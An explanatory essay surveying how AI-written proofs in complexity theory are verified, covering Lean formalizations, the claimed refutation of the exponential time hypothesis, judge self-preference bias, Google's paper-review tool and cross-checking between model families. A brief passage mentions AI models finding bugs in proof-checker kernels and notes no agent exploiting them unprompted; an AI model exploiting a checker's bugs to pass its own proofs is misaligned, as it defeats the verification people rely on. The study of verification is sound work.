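*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, September 2026) compares selected parts of Anthropic's files with the papers they cite. The final statement is the right one, but some intermediate results cover only the special cases the proof needs, and others use different definitions from the papers. Asher found no error in either version from the differences he or she investigated.

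Lean can check a prose proof if it is forced to follow the written argument, though it is stricter than a human reader. *LeanSide* (2026) tests a system that translates natural-language proofs into Lean step by step. The system seldom passed a faulty proof, but it marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete. *FaithSieve* (2026) explains that Lean's result on a single step can mislead unless the system has picked out the right step and stated it faithfully, because a failed translation looks like a failed proof.

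### Who should read the statement

A model that misreads a sentence while translating it will probably misread it again when comparing it with its own Lean code, much as the critic in ProofCouncil misread two problems the same way the author did. Formal proofs therefore still require a choice between self-checking and cross-checking, but the check is now of how the model read the statements and definitions.

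The most direct evidence concerns favouritism. In *Beyond Gold Standards*, Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B translate the same competition problems into the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle. Another model from each family then scored the translations from 0 to 1.

| Language | Judge | GPT-4.1's translations | Qwen2.5-7B's translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
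| Lean | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.891 | 0.703 | 0.188 |
| Lean | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.621 | 0.461 | 0.160 |
| Isabelle | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.203 |
| Isabelle | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.773 | 0.623 | 0.150 |

Both judges, neither of which scored its own translations, gave higher scores to GPT-4.1's, so Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that judges favour their own family. The test is weak because GPT-4.1 was so much better that a mild bias could not have changed the order. In both languages, the difference was also larger in the GPT judge's scores than in the Qwen judge's. A slight bias in each judge towards its own family would produce this pattern, but so could the judges' different use of the scale.

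People are also an imperfect standard for such judgements. Two human evaluators who ranked three translations of each problem agreed on about 70% of the pairwise comparisons. Human-written translations in standard collections also contain mistakes. In one that Zhang and colleagues cite, the original says that the greatest lower bound of a set A equals minus the least upper bound of the set of its negatives, but the Lean version omits the minus sign.

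Studies of other kinds of text suggest that self-preference varies by model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine were harsher on it and three were close to neutral. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that panels of models from different families reduce the bias of any one judge. None of this evidence shows whether a translator misses its own mistranslations more often than another model does.

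Some safeguards work even with a single model. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that first deletes the comments from AI-written Lean code, since a comment such as "Goldbach's conjecture" would reveal the intended statement to the judge. One agent then translates the code back into prose without seeing the original prose. The judge compares the two prose versions and also compares the code directly with the original. For the audit of Fermat's Last Theorem, Asher had one agent report differences and a second challenge the report, which led to corrections.

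A model can also find a mismatch in its own developer's files. GPT-6 Astra explained both discrepancies in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files in little more than three minutes each, but Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma or bound to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation.

*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) combines checking by models, by Lean and by a person. Claude and GPT-6 Astra agents found the proofs, wrote the Lean files and reviewed each other's work, and Lean checked the steps. Some deductions take results from other papers as hypotheses. Lean's list of axioms does not include these hypotheses, so a reader has to look for them in the theorem statements. The author personally checked the main definitions and statements.

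## Natural-language checking in complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how much time, memory or communication a computer needs to solve a problem. One of its central classes, NP, contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a completed Sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Most researchers believe no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that, in practice, good programs can solve or approximate many of the instances people care about.

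To prove that a problem is NP-hard, an author usually gives a reduction, a fast procedure that turns every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. The proof must show that the answer stays the same, whether it is "yes" or "no". A program can partly check this by applying the reduction to small instances, solving both versions by trying every possibility, and comparing the answers.

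Agreement on small instances can mislead, though. One false claim is that three colours are enough to give linked points different colours in any network without four points all linked to each other. This holds for every network of up to five points but fails for a ring of five points with a sixth point linked to all of them. The ring alone needs three colours, so the sixth point needs a fourth, yet no four points are all linked to each other.

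Lower bounds, which state that no algorithm can solve a problem within certain limits, are even harder to test because they cover algorithms that nobody has thought of.

### O'Donnell's NP-hardness proof

In 2015, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer posted two open problems during a programme at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. He tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on them in 2026, but it made only partial progress. Ryan O'Donnell, a colleague who works in a different part of the field, then suggested to the model that it first try to prove NP-hardness. The model produced a proof for one of the problems on the first attempt, after running for nearly an hour.

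The proof was more than seven pages long. In *Even more on AI and math*, a post on the blog AI fails, Conitzer describes struggling to see the intuition behind it or to remember all its notation. Conitzer and O'Donnell both gave the proof back to "the AI" to look for faults, including by checking many examples, and it found none. The checker was almost certainly the same model that wrote the proof, because Conitzer mentions no model from another company and later writes of putting ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "back" to work on a second proof.

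One such acceptance about triples the odds that a proof is correct, given the error rates that *AdvancedMathBench* measured for GPT-5.5. Even odds would become a probability of about 75%. A second acceptance by the same model would add much less evidence. The examples may have added more, especially if the model worked them out with a program rather than with the reasoning that produced the proof.

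Conitzer suspected that the proof was correct, mostly because of this repeated questioning, but decided that writing a new proof would be easier than understanding the old one. The new proof is two pages long and establishes a slightly stronger result, so it confirms the theorem without relying on ChatGPT's argument. The original seven-page proof could still contain an error that the model missed, since a wrong proof can have a true conclusion.

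Conitzer and O'Donnell each had ChatGPT 5.5 Pro criticise the new proof as well. Both copies eventually accepted it, but Conitzer's copy produced more praise and O'Donnell's more requests for greater precision. The difference could come from chance, the instructions or the information each copy had about its user. Conitzer found that both sets of comments improved the proof. Because a person wrote the proof, this second check is no evidence about how well the model judges its own work.

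### GPT-5 and the QMA paper

In one case from September 2025, when models could seldom write a whole research proof, experts did all the checking. Scott Aaronson and Freek Witteveen were studying QMA, a quantum counterpart of NP. In a QMA protocol, a prover called Merlin sends a quantum state to a verifier called Arthur, who tests it on a quantum computer. If the answer is "yes", some state must convince Arthur with probability at least 2/3. If the answer is "no", no state may convince him with probability greater than 1/3.

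Nobody knows whether the first probability can always be raised to exactly 1. In June 2025, Stacey Jeffery and Witteveen showed how to bring it so close to 1 that the gap shrinks doubly exponentially, like 1/2^(2ⁿ). Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that no method that treats Arthur's test as a black box could do better.

In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), Aaronson recounts how he and a coauthor got stuck on a problem about a matrix that depends on an angle θ. They had to show that its largest eigenvalue, which is the probability that Arthur accepts the best state Merlin can send, could not stay too close to 1 over a range of angles if it was low elsewhere. GPT-5 Thinking spent five minutes on the problem and gave a confident, plausible and wrong answer. Aaronson explained the mistake, and the model tried again. After a few such rounds, within half an hour, it suggested adding up 1/(1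 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ.

The sum becomes huge if any eigenvalue is very close to 1, and mathematicians have bounds on how fast a function of this kind can grow as θ changes. Aaronson and Witteveen could easily check that the idea worked without any help from AI. Soon after the post appeared, a reader, Phillip Harris, suggested multiplying the factors (1 − λ) instead. An invented example with four eigenvalues shows that both functions detect a value close to 1:

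| Eigenvalues | Sum of 1/(1 − λ) | Product of (1 − λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | about 1,004 | about 0.0005 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | about 5.2 | about 0.35 |

The product is easier to work with because it is a polynomial in cos θ and sin θ, while the sum is a ratio of polynomials. Suppose that the matrix has q eigenvalues and that Arthur's error on "yes" instances is at most δ. The product is then at most δ on those instances. On the "no" instance, every eigenvalue is at most 1/3, so the product is at least (2/3)^q. If Arthur consults the black box t times, a standard theorem limits the growth between the two to a factor of exp(16utq), where u is a constant. Therefore

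δ ≥ (2/3)^q · exp(−16utq)

Each additional quantum bit in Merlin's state doubles q, so the bound is doubly exponentially small, matching Jeffery and Witteveen's result. The revised version of *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen, 2025) adopted the product. GPT-5's final suggestion was not wrong, but the published proof no longer requires it.

In a comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Sam Hopkins reported that exchanges with a chatbot often ended in arguments with hidden bugs that took a long time to find. Hopkins had also tried using another chatbot as a reviewer, with limited success. In another comment, Geoffrey Irving described making a conceptual mistake in a calculation and then giving GPT-5 the same question. The model made the same mistake and reached the same wrong result, then solved the problem as soon as Irving pointed out the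 error. A human checker's errors are therefore not always independent of a model's.

### Feedback for authors at STOC 2026

In November 2025, Google offered automatic feedback to authors submitting papers to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the time the trial ended. The tool used an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. It sent each author a summary of the paper and lists of possible mistakes and minor corrections. The conference's reviewers did not see this feedback.

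Google ran a similar trial in January 2026 for ICML, a machine-learning conference, with a version that also examined experiments. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, surveyed the authors:

| Response | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found it very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
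| Found the comments mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Had a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

The 11.6% at STOC is about 14 people. Vijay Vazirani wrote that the tool had found a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm, in time to fix it. Another author had overlooked an "embarrassingly simple" bug for months and had to change or add seven or eight pages to repair it. The tool also found many small errors, such as reversed inequalities.

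Nearly all the STOC respondents would use the tool again, although only a little over half found its comments mostly grounded. This makes sense because a missed error could invalidate an author's whole paper, while a false alarm may take only a few minutes to dismiss. The model's faulty reasoning caused some of the false alarms. STOC's *Experimental Program*, the invitation to authors, had also warned that the tool might object to steps that rely on folklore, meaning results that specialists know but seldom write out.

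The two surveys cannot provide a false acceptance rate, because the tool did not pass or fail papers and nobody knows how many errors it missed. Jayaram and colleagues note that reviewers rarely check STOC proofs in full, so later reviewing would not reveal every missed error. The surveys also received only 857 responses, although the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and authors with a dramatic story may have been more likely to reply.

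Jayaram and colleagues measured missed errors using 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known mistakes in equations or proofs, all of which had led to corrections or retractions. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the mistakes, while the newer version of the tool, using the same model, found 26. The tool divides a paper into overlapping segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and has agents review each segment with the full paper available. A final agent combines their reports and uses web searches to remove objections based on invented papers or theorems.

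The extra machinery is meant to avoid the false alarms that come with simple repetition. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a checker that, on each run, raises ten objections and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. After ten runs, the author would have about 100 objections to read and could expect to find one critical error among them. Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false alarms their own tool raised on the 26 papers, so the test doesn't show whether it avoided this problem. The mistakes were also public before the test, so some may have been in the model's training data.

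An earlier case from Google shows how much the instructions can matter. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, had Gemini review a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough in short, quickly checkable proofs of computations. Standard instructions tend to produce superficial reviews, so they told the model to write a review, check its own objections for invented faults, and refine its analysis over several rounds. Gemini found a fatal flaw that the first human readers had missed. The preprint's definition required a consistency property to hold perfectly, but its construction guaranteed the property only statistically, with a small chance of failure.

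The results show that Gemini can find serious errors in complexity-theory proofs. But people wrote the preprint and, as far as is known, most of the STOC submissions, so the results do not show whether Gemini would overlook its own errors more often than GPT's or Claude's.

### Checking by rewriting

On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved the decades-old problem of finding a minimum spanning tree in linear time without random choices. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, and linear time means time proportional to the network's size, n. An earlier linear-time algorithm relied on random choices. The best earlier algorithm without them took about n·α(n) steps, where α is a function that grows extremely slowly, as Aaronson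 (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

According to the paper, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. Its authors carefully verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Running the new algorithm on many networks and comparing its answers with those of an old one could have helped with part of the verification. But α(n) is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist, so no timing experiment could distinguish n·α(n) from linear time, and a reader has to check the argument for the running time.

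Rewriting a proof forces the author to work through every step, which makes it harder to skim past a gap. But the published proof is then no longer the one the model wrote, so readers cannot tell from the paper how many errors, if any, Khanna and colleagues repaired. The paper is less than two weeks old, so other specialists have had little time to confirm the result.

Some authors rewrite proofs to understand them better, which can affect the results they publish. For *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026), ChatGPT 6 Astra refuted a conjecture about how far extra points and links can shorten routes through a directed network. The authors simplified the result over many rounds and wrote the short proof of its basic version from scratch. Astra then helped them use their framework to reach a lower bound of n^(1/56). Earlier manuscripts by ChatGPT had claimed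 bounds as high as n^(1/26), but these did not fit the framework and had no transparent explanation, so the authors published the weaker bound. The stronger claims might be correct, or a checker might have found errors in them.

A second company's model can help with this kind of work without checking the proof. In *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol proved that a problem about programs with a stack needs at least N^(3/2) steps, and then seemed to get stuck. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 helped the authors understand, structure and polish that proof, though the authors do not describe this help as a search for errors. They could then ask GPT better questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra found the technique that raised the bound to N².

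Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions a similar exchange in which Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one. Such a rewrite may fill a gap in the proof without flagging it, as lenient checkers do.

People can also be well placed to check a construction without any rewriting. For one of the hardness results in *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026), the authors had explored similar reductions before GPT-5.5 Pro found the construction that led to a proof. They knew what the construction had to achieve and probably where earlier attempts had failed.

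### One company's model on another's proof

*Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) has the clearest division of labour between two companies' models. Resolution is a simple proof system whose only rule combines "A or B" with "not A or C" to give "B or C". The paper proves that resolution has no short proof that multiplication is associative, when this fact is stated in logical formulas. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the main ideas and the core proof. While verifying it, the author reformulated the definitions, lemmas and proofs with help from Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.1 then wrote a Lean version of the main theorems.

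This is close to cross-checking, but the author and Claude did the rewriting together, and the paper lists no errors that either found in GPT's proof. The Lean version confirms the main theorems as the file states them. No established Lean library covered this subject, so the file needed its own definitions. The author inspected these definitions but warns that they could still be a source of error.

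*Riesz Energy Subset Selection in the Euclidean Plane is NP-Hard* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what a model's review found. The problem is to choose points from a given set to minimize their total energy, which depends on the distances between them. The reduction relies on comparing energies, so a small numerical error could change which choice is best. Claude Fable 5 audited the second version of the manuscript and recalculated several constants as exact fractions. It found gaps in the presentation, including a missing explicit bound on an error term, and the author corrected them. The audit report is public.

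However, the author had already used both ChatGPT and Claude while developing the proof, including in earlier attempts to break it, and does not credit the core argument to a model from a company other than Claude's. The audit shows that a model can do useful, reproducible checking on a long reduction, but it does not show that a model from another family was needed.

In other papers, the roles are even harder to separate. *The Complexity of Choosing Parity Projections* (2026) used ChatGPT and Claude both to develop arguments and to review them. The models also wrote programs that compare finite truth tables, and the paper describes these checks as supplementary to the proofs. For *Lossless Hardness Condensation in Deterministic Communication Complexity* (2026), Claude models reviewed drafts of proofs, but the disclosure groups this with editorial suggestions and does not list any errors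 found.

*Counting Is Easier than Optimizing Exponential Bounds in Ordered Quota Systems* (2026) used only one family of models, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, both to derive and to check proofs. The paper states that these internal checks do not replace independent human review, and it explicitly does not claim that a human author has checked every proof. Some proofs may therefore have been checked only by these models.

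None of these papers properly tests cross-checking, because none compares the prover's own verdict on a fixed proof with an outside model's. The resolution paper comes closest to having a separate prover, and the Riesz paper to recording what the checker found.

### Missing failures

More published successes would not show how often checkers accept wrong proofs. Suppose 100 groups each have a proof written by a model, 80 of the proofs are correct, and each group publishes only if a checker accepts its proof. If the checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, 78 groups publish, six of them with a wrong proof. If it accepts only 10% of wrong proofs, 74 publish, two of them with a wrong proof. In both cases, every published paper could truthfully report that the checker found no remaining error, so readers could not tell from these reports which checker had missed more wrong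 proofs.

Authors also have little reason to write about failed attempts. According to Leech and colleagues, the 372 problems for which OpenAI reported results in October 2026 came from about 4,000 that it had given its model. The other attempts could show how often OpenAI's checks rejected a wrong proof, or a correct one. The three withdrawn proofs are a small and unusual sample of the errors. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the withdrawals came in less than 24 hours, so they include only mistakes that were found quickly.

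Two successful attempts at the same problem may not be independent. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two teams that submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography just over three hours apart. Both had used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Seyoon Ragavan checked the model's progress every two hours and redirected it when necessary, while Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai used a system designed to pursue and criticise possible solutions. Both teams reviewed the proofs themselves, and two outside specialists found the results convincing. These human reviews are better evidence that the proofs are correct than the agreement between two runs of one model.

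Just before posting the paper, Ananth also remembered having seen the model's proposed construction somewhere. Other researchers had published essentially the same construction earlier that year, but had not proved the stronger form of security. Checking the proof for errors would not have revealed the earlier publication, because a sound construction is not necessarily new.

Audit reports like the one for the Riesz paper would be more informative if authors also published the reports that ended a project. Each would need to include the exact draft, the names of the prover and checker, and the instructions. Other researchers could then give the same drafts to different models and count how many of the fatal errors each found.

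## Lean-checked results in complexity theory

In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. Both companies published a paper and a Lean proof. Lean's kernel checked the steps of the formal proofs. Copies of the prover, outside readers and another company's model worked on what the kernel did not check, and enough of them recorded their work that their contributions can be told apart.

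### 3-SAT and the new time bound

The problem is called 3-SAT. It starts with a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true at once. For example:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z) and (not x or y or not z)

Each of these clauses rules out one of the eight possible settings. The first rules out the setting where x, y and z are all false. Four settings remain, including the one where all three are true, so the answer is "yes". With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

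Some algorithms for 3-SAT are much faster than trying every assignment. Uwe Schöning published one in 1999 that uses random choices and takes about 1.33ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.415n), for n variables. Its running time still doubles with every two or three extra variables. In the same year, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, which would limit such improvements. Refuting the hypothesis would require beating 2^(cn) for every positive c.

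OpenAI's algorithm does this. Fortnow gives its running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of clauses and O hides constant factors. The first part grows only polynomially and hardly matters. In the second part, the number multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c. The algorithm also counts the solutions and handles clauses of any fixed length, so it refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis too.

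OpenAI's Lean theorem has a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The table shows the coefficient of n in the exponent, using base-2 logarithms and taking the hidden constants to be 1. If the coefficient is 1 or more, the bound is no better than that for trying every setting.

| Number of variables | Bound in the paper | Bound in the Lean theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 2^256 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
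| 2^4,096 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 2^1,048,576 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Both columns approach zero, so either bound refutes the hypothesis. The weaker one only takes effect later.

Neither has any practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation's parameters that the version of the algorithm with the best bound simply tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. A test run on any formula that a computer could store would therefore only test exhaustive search. As with the new spanning-tree algorithm, experiments cannot support the running-time claim, so all the evidence for it has to come from checking the proof.

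The result also leaves many hard problems as hard as before. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Theorems of the form "if ETH is true, this problem needs that much time" no longer give evidence for their conclusions, although those conclusions may still hold. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), a news article that quotes both companies' documents.

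### Who checked what

Lean's kernel accepted every step of both formal proofs. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that volunteers also reran them with independent checkers. This precaution is more valuable now that AI models are good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in the kernel and its alternatives. He has seen no AI agent exploit one of these bugs without being told to.

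The formal statement needed a different kind of check. If a Lean file proved only that some algorithm solves 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(n/2) steps, the kernel would accept the proof, but Schöning's algorithm already achieves that bound, and the result would not refute the exponential time hypothesis. Someone has to confirm that the theorem beats 2^(cn) for every c > 0.

Novaknown quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that other instances of the same models reviewed the Lean proof, and that AI models compared it with the printed one. This kind of self-checking is weakest against a definition that the prover misunderstood. Anthropic kept the file with the statement short so that people could read it, but its paper said that no person was known to have read it yet.

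Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, examined OpenAI's formal statement and published his conclusion the day after the announcement. He found that it correctly states the intended result with the weaker bound, and he said explicitly that he was not judging the proof. According to Novaknown, Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. That comparison is necessary only for a reader who wants to rely on a paper's own theorem. To learn whether ETH is false, a reader needs to compare the formal statement with the textbook definition of the hypothesis.

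This much attention is unusual. In mid-November, for example, Xena noted that nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on the Lean code in OpenAI's big October release.

The definition of a "step" also needed attention, because both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers state running times for a model of an ordinary computer. A hard problem can look easy if a single step is allowed to do too much. For example, theorists have known since the 1970s that a machine able to add, multiply and divide whole numbers of any length in one step could solve 3-SAT in polynomially many steps. Nothing suggests that either company's machine allowed such steps, but the argument linking each machine to an ordinary computer was informal.

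Carlos Toledo, who builds verification tools with Claude, pointed out this gap on the day of the announcement. On 6 November, he reported Lean proofs that close it for both companies' results. Claude agents wrote the connecting proofs. Toledo's records, as Novaknown summarises them, list several limitations. Some connecting steps are still in prose. The checked files are modified copies of the companies' originals. A reviewing agent approved part of the work, which Toledo says does not amount to human approval. Readers still have to judge for themselves whether the Lean definition of ETH matches the textbook one.

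| What was checked | Checker | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of both formal proofs | Lean's kernel and independent checkers | By program |
| Anthropic's Lean proof and its match with the paper | Instances of the same Anthropic models | Self-check |
| OpenAI's formal statement | Szeider | By a person |
| Both formal statements | Busnello | By a person |
| Link from Anthropic's machine to an ordinary computer | Claude agents, then the kernel | Within one model family |
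| Link from OpenAI's machine to an ordinary computer | Claude agents, then the kernel | Across model families |

The last row comes closest to cross-checking by a model from another developer. But the agents were asked to extend OpenAI's result, not to judge it, and the kernel checked whether the extension was valid. Claude's independence from OpenAI's model therefore made no difference to the formal steps. It could have affected the prose steps and how the agents understood OpenAI's definitions, but nobody has measured that.

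### Fortnow's doubt about complexity theory in Lean

Weeks earlier, it was unclear whether such results could be formalized in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (9 September 2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow discussed the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by that of the human one. He suspected that it was very large in complexity theory and that this was why so few of the field's theorems existed in Lean.

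*Complexity and Lean* (15 October 2026) gives an example. Clemens Lautemann proved in the 1980s that any problem a fast algorithm can solve with random choices also has a description of the form "there exist strings such that, for all strings, a quick test succeeds". The hard part of the proof is an argument about probabilities, which Claude could put into Lean without much trouble. The Lean proof did require care with details that people skip. The argument requires nᵏ · 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the input's length and k is a constant. With k = 3, this fails for lengths from 2 to 9, so short inputs need separate treatment.

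The trouble came from a step so obvious that Fortnow had left it out when he wrote about the proof the year before. The quick test compares strings bit by bit and combines the results, which clearly takes polynomial time. But proving this in Lean means describing a machine that runs the test and counting its steps. Fortnow also tried a definition of polynomial time that avoids machines. With that definition, comparing two strings bit by bit took four helper functions and a specially designed recursion, and he expected larger theorems to be far worse.

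Before Fortnow published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of L = RL = BPL, one of the results that had prompted the question. He added a note about the release and wondered whether readers should now ignore the whole post. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. RL and BPL are the versions that allow random choices and a small chance of error, so the theorem means that randomness does not let a computer with so little memory solve more problems.

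The disproof of ETH followed 11 days later. It suggests that Fortnow was right about where the difficulty lies but that the difficulty no longer stops anyone. Linking the result to an ordinary computer requires the kind of tedious argument about machines he had described, and both companies left it out of their Lean proofs. Claude agents then supplied most of it within two weeks. Long formal proofs that used to take volunteers months of work now take a model computing time.

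### The examination

OpenAI also recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to study the proof, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Novaknown, citing the magazine Science, reports that the three took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement, and that Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers. In *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the three wrote to colleagues in theoretical computer science about the "claimed refutation" and invited them to take part.

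By 28 November they had issued no report and set no date for one. They had proposed an online meeting before the end of 2026, and a conference may follow in 2027. They have warned that their involvement does not certify the result. Impagliazzo told Science that, as far as he was concerned, "this is not 100% certain".

Because the kernel has already accepted the formal proof, the examiners mainly need to decide whether its definitions express ETH as textbooks state it. They also need to read the parts of OpenAI's paper that its Lean file leaves out, including the sharper time bound. Those parts are natural-language proofs, with the usual risk of errors. They also differ somewhat from what the model first wrote, because a team spent ten days rewriting OpenAI's first version, which was "completely unreadable", according to Science.

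Novaknown compares the situation with László Babai's fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Babai's analysis of the algorithm stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, which Babai repaired within days. The comparison justifies caution about the two papers, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt the theorem. Babai's proof had no formal version, and the kernel would have rejected a formal proof containing an error of that kind.

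Novaknown also reports that no person has confirmed either company's proof. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written and posted a simpler proof with weaker bounds. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the argument. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof in late November that they call elementary and self-contained. They credit ChatGPT with extensive help in exploring definitions and turning sketches into proofs, but say that the main ideas behind the constructions are theirs.

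Like Conitzer's new version of ChatGPT's NP-hardness proof, these proofs support the theorem but don't show that the original text is correct. They are also easier to check, because an expert can read 18 self-contained pages and decide whether ETH is false without trusting either company's definitions, Lean files or models.

### What agreement between two labs adds

If the formal statement faithfully expresses the theorem and Lean's kernel is sound, one Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem. A second proof helps only if there is an error outside the derivation, such as in the formal statement or the kernel.

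Both companies used Lean, so a bug in its kernel could in principle affect both proofs, but two different files would each have to trigger it. Rerunning a single proof with independent checkers is an easier and more direct test, and volunteers have already done it.

The more serious possibility is an unfaithful statement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of formal statements of this difficulty have a flaw that makes them easier to prove. If the two companies' mistakes were independent, both statements would be flawed in 0.04% of cases. If the mistakes had a correlation of 0.3, the earlier formula for two checkers gives 0.6%. One expert who reads a single statement and catches nine in ten such flaws would reduce the risk to 0.2%. At that correlation, then, carefully reading one short file reduces the risk more than a second proof does.

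Some correlation between the models is likely. Both companies' models took the same shortcut by counting steps on a theoretical machine and describing the link to an ordinary computer in prose rather than in Lean. This was not an error, but models that learned from the same textbooks and Lean libraries could also misstate a definition in the same way.

According to Novaknown, both papers state the same unusual bound, with log log n divided by the square root of log n. Two wrong arguments would seldom reach the same complicated formula by accident, just as different models' wrong answers to competition problems usually varied. The matching bounds are therefore much stronger evidence than two verdicts of "correct" from model checkers, which can coincide far more easily. However, both models found their algorithms on the same day, 16 October, and may have built on the same published ideas, so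 a false lemma in that literature could have misled both. The Lean proofs rule out such an error in everything they cover.

OpenAI's Lean theorem does not include the sharper bound, but according to Novaknown's comparison, Anthropic's Lean proof covers its paper's main theorem, which does include it. An algorithm that fast therefore exists, even if OpenAI's own derivation of the bound contains a mistake.

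### Three other results

People understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture much sooner. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009. It concerns low-degree polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1, and it says that if such a polynomial varies substantially, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on its value. When n is large, no single bit has much influence on the average of n bits, but the average also hardly varies, so it is not a counterexample. The theorem implies that for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually cannot find the answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical one.

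The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with an unreleased Claude model and announced the result in early November. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he has not yet understood the proof, but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because experts have gone through it and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition. The certificate rules out a hidden error in the steps, which is a real danger with this problem, since Aaronson had blogged in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong. The experts know what the conjecture is supposed to mean and would probably notice if the proof established something else.

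VP ≠ VNP resembles the ETH case more closely, because two companies proved it separately. Aaronson wrote, in the post that discusses the spanning-tree algorithm, that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November, both with Lean versions. The theorem is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the theorem rules out any method of computing the permanent that uses only polynomially many additions and multiplications.

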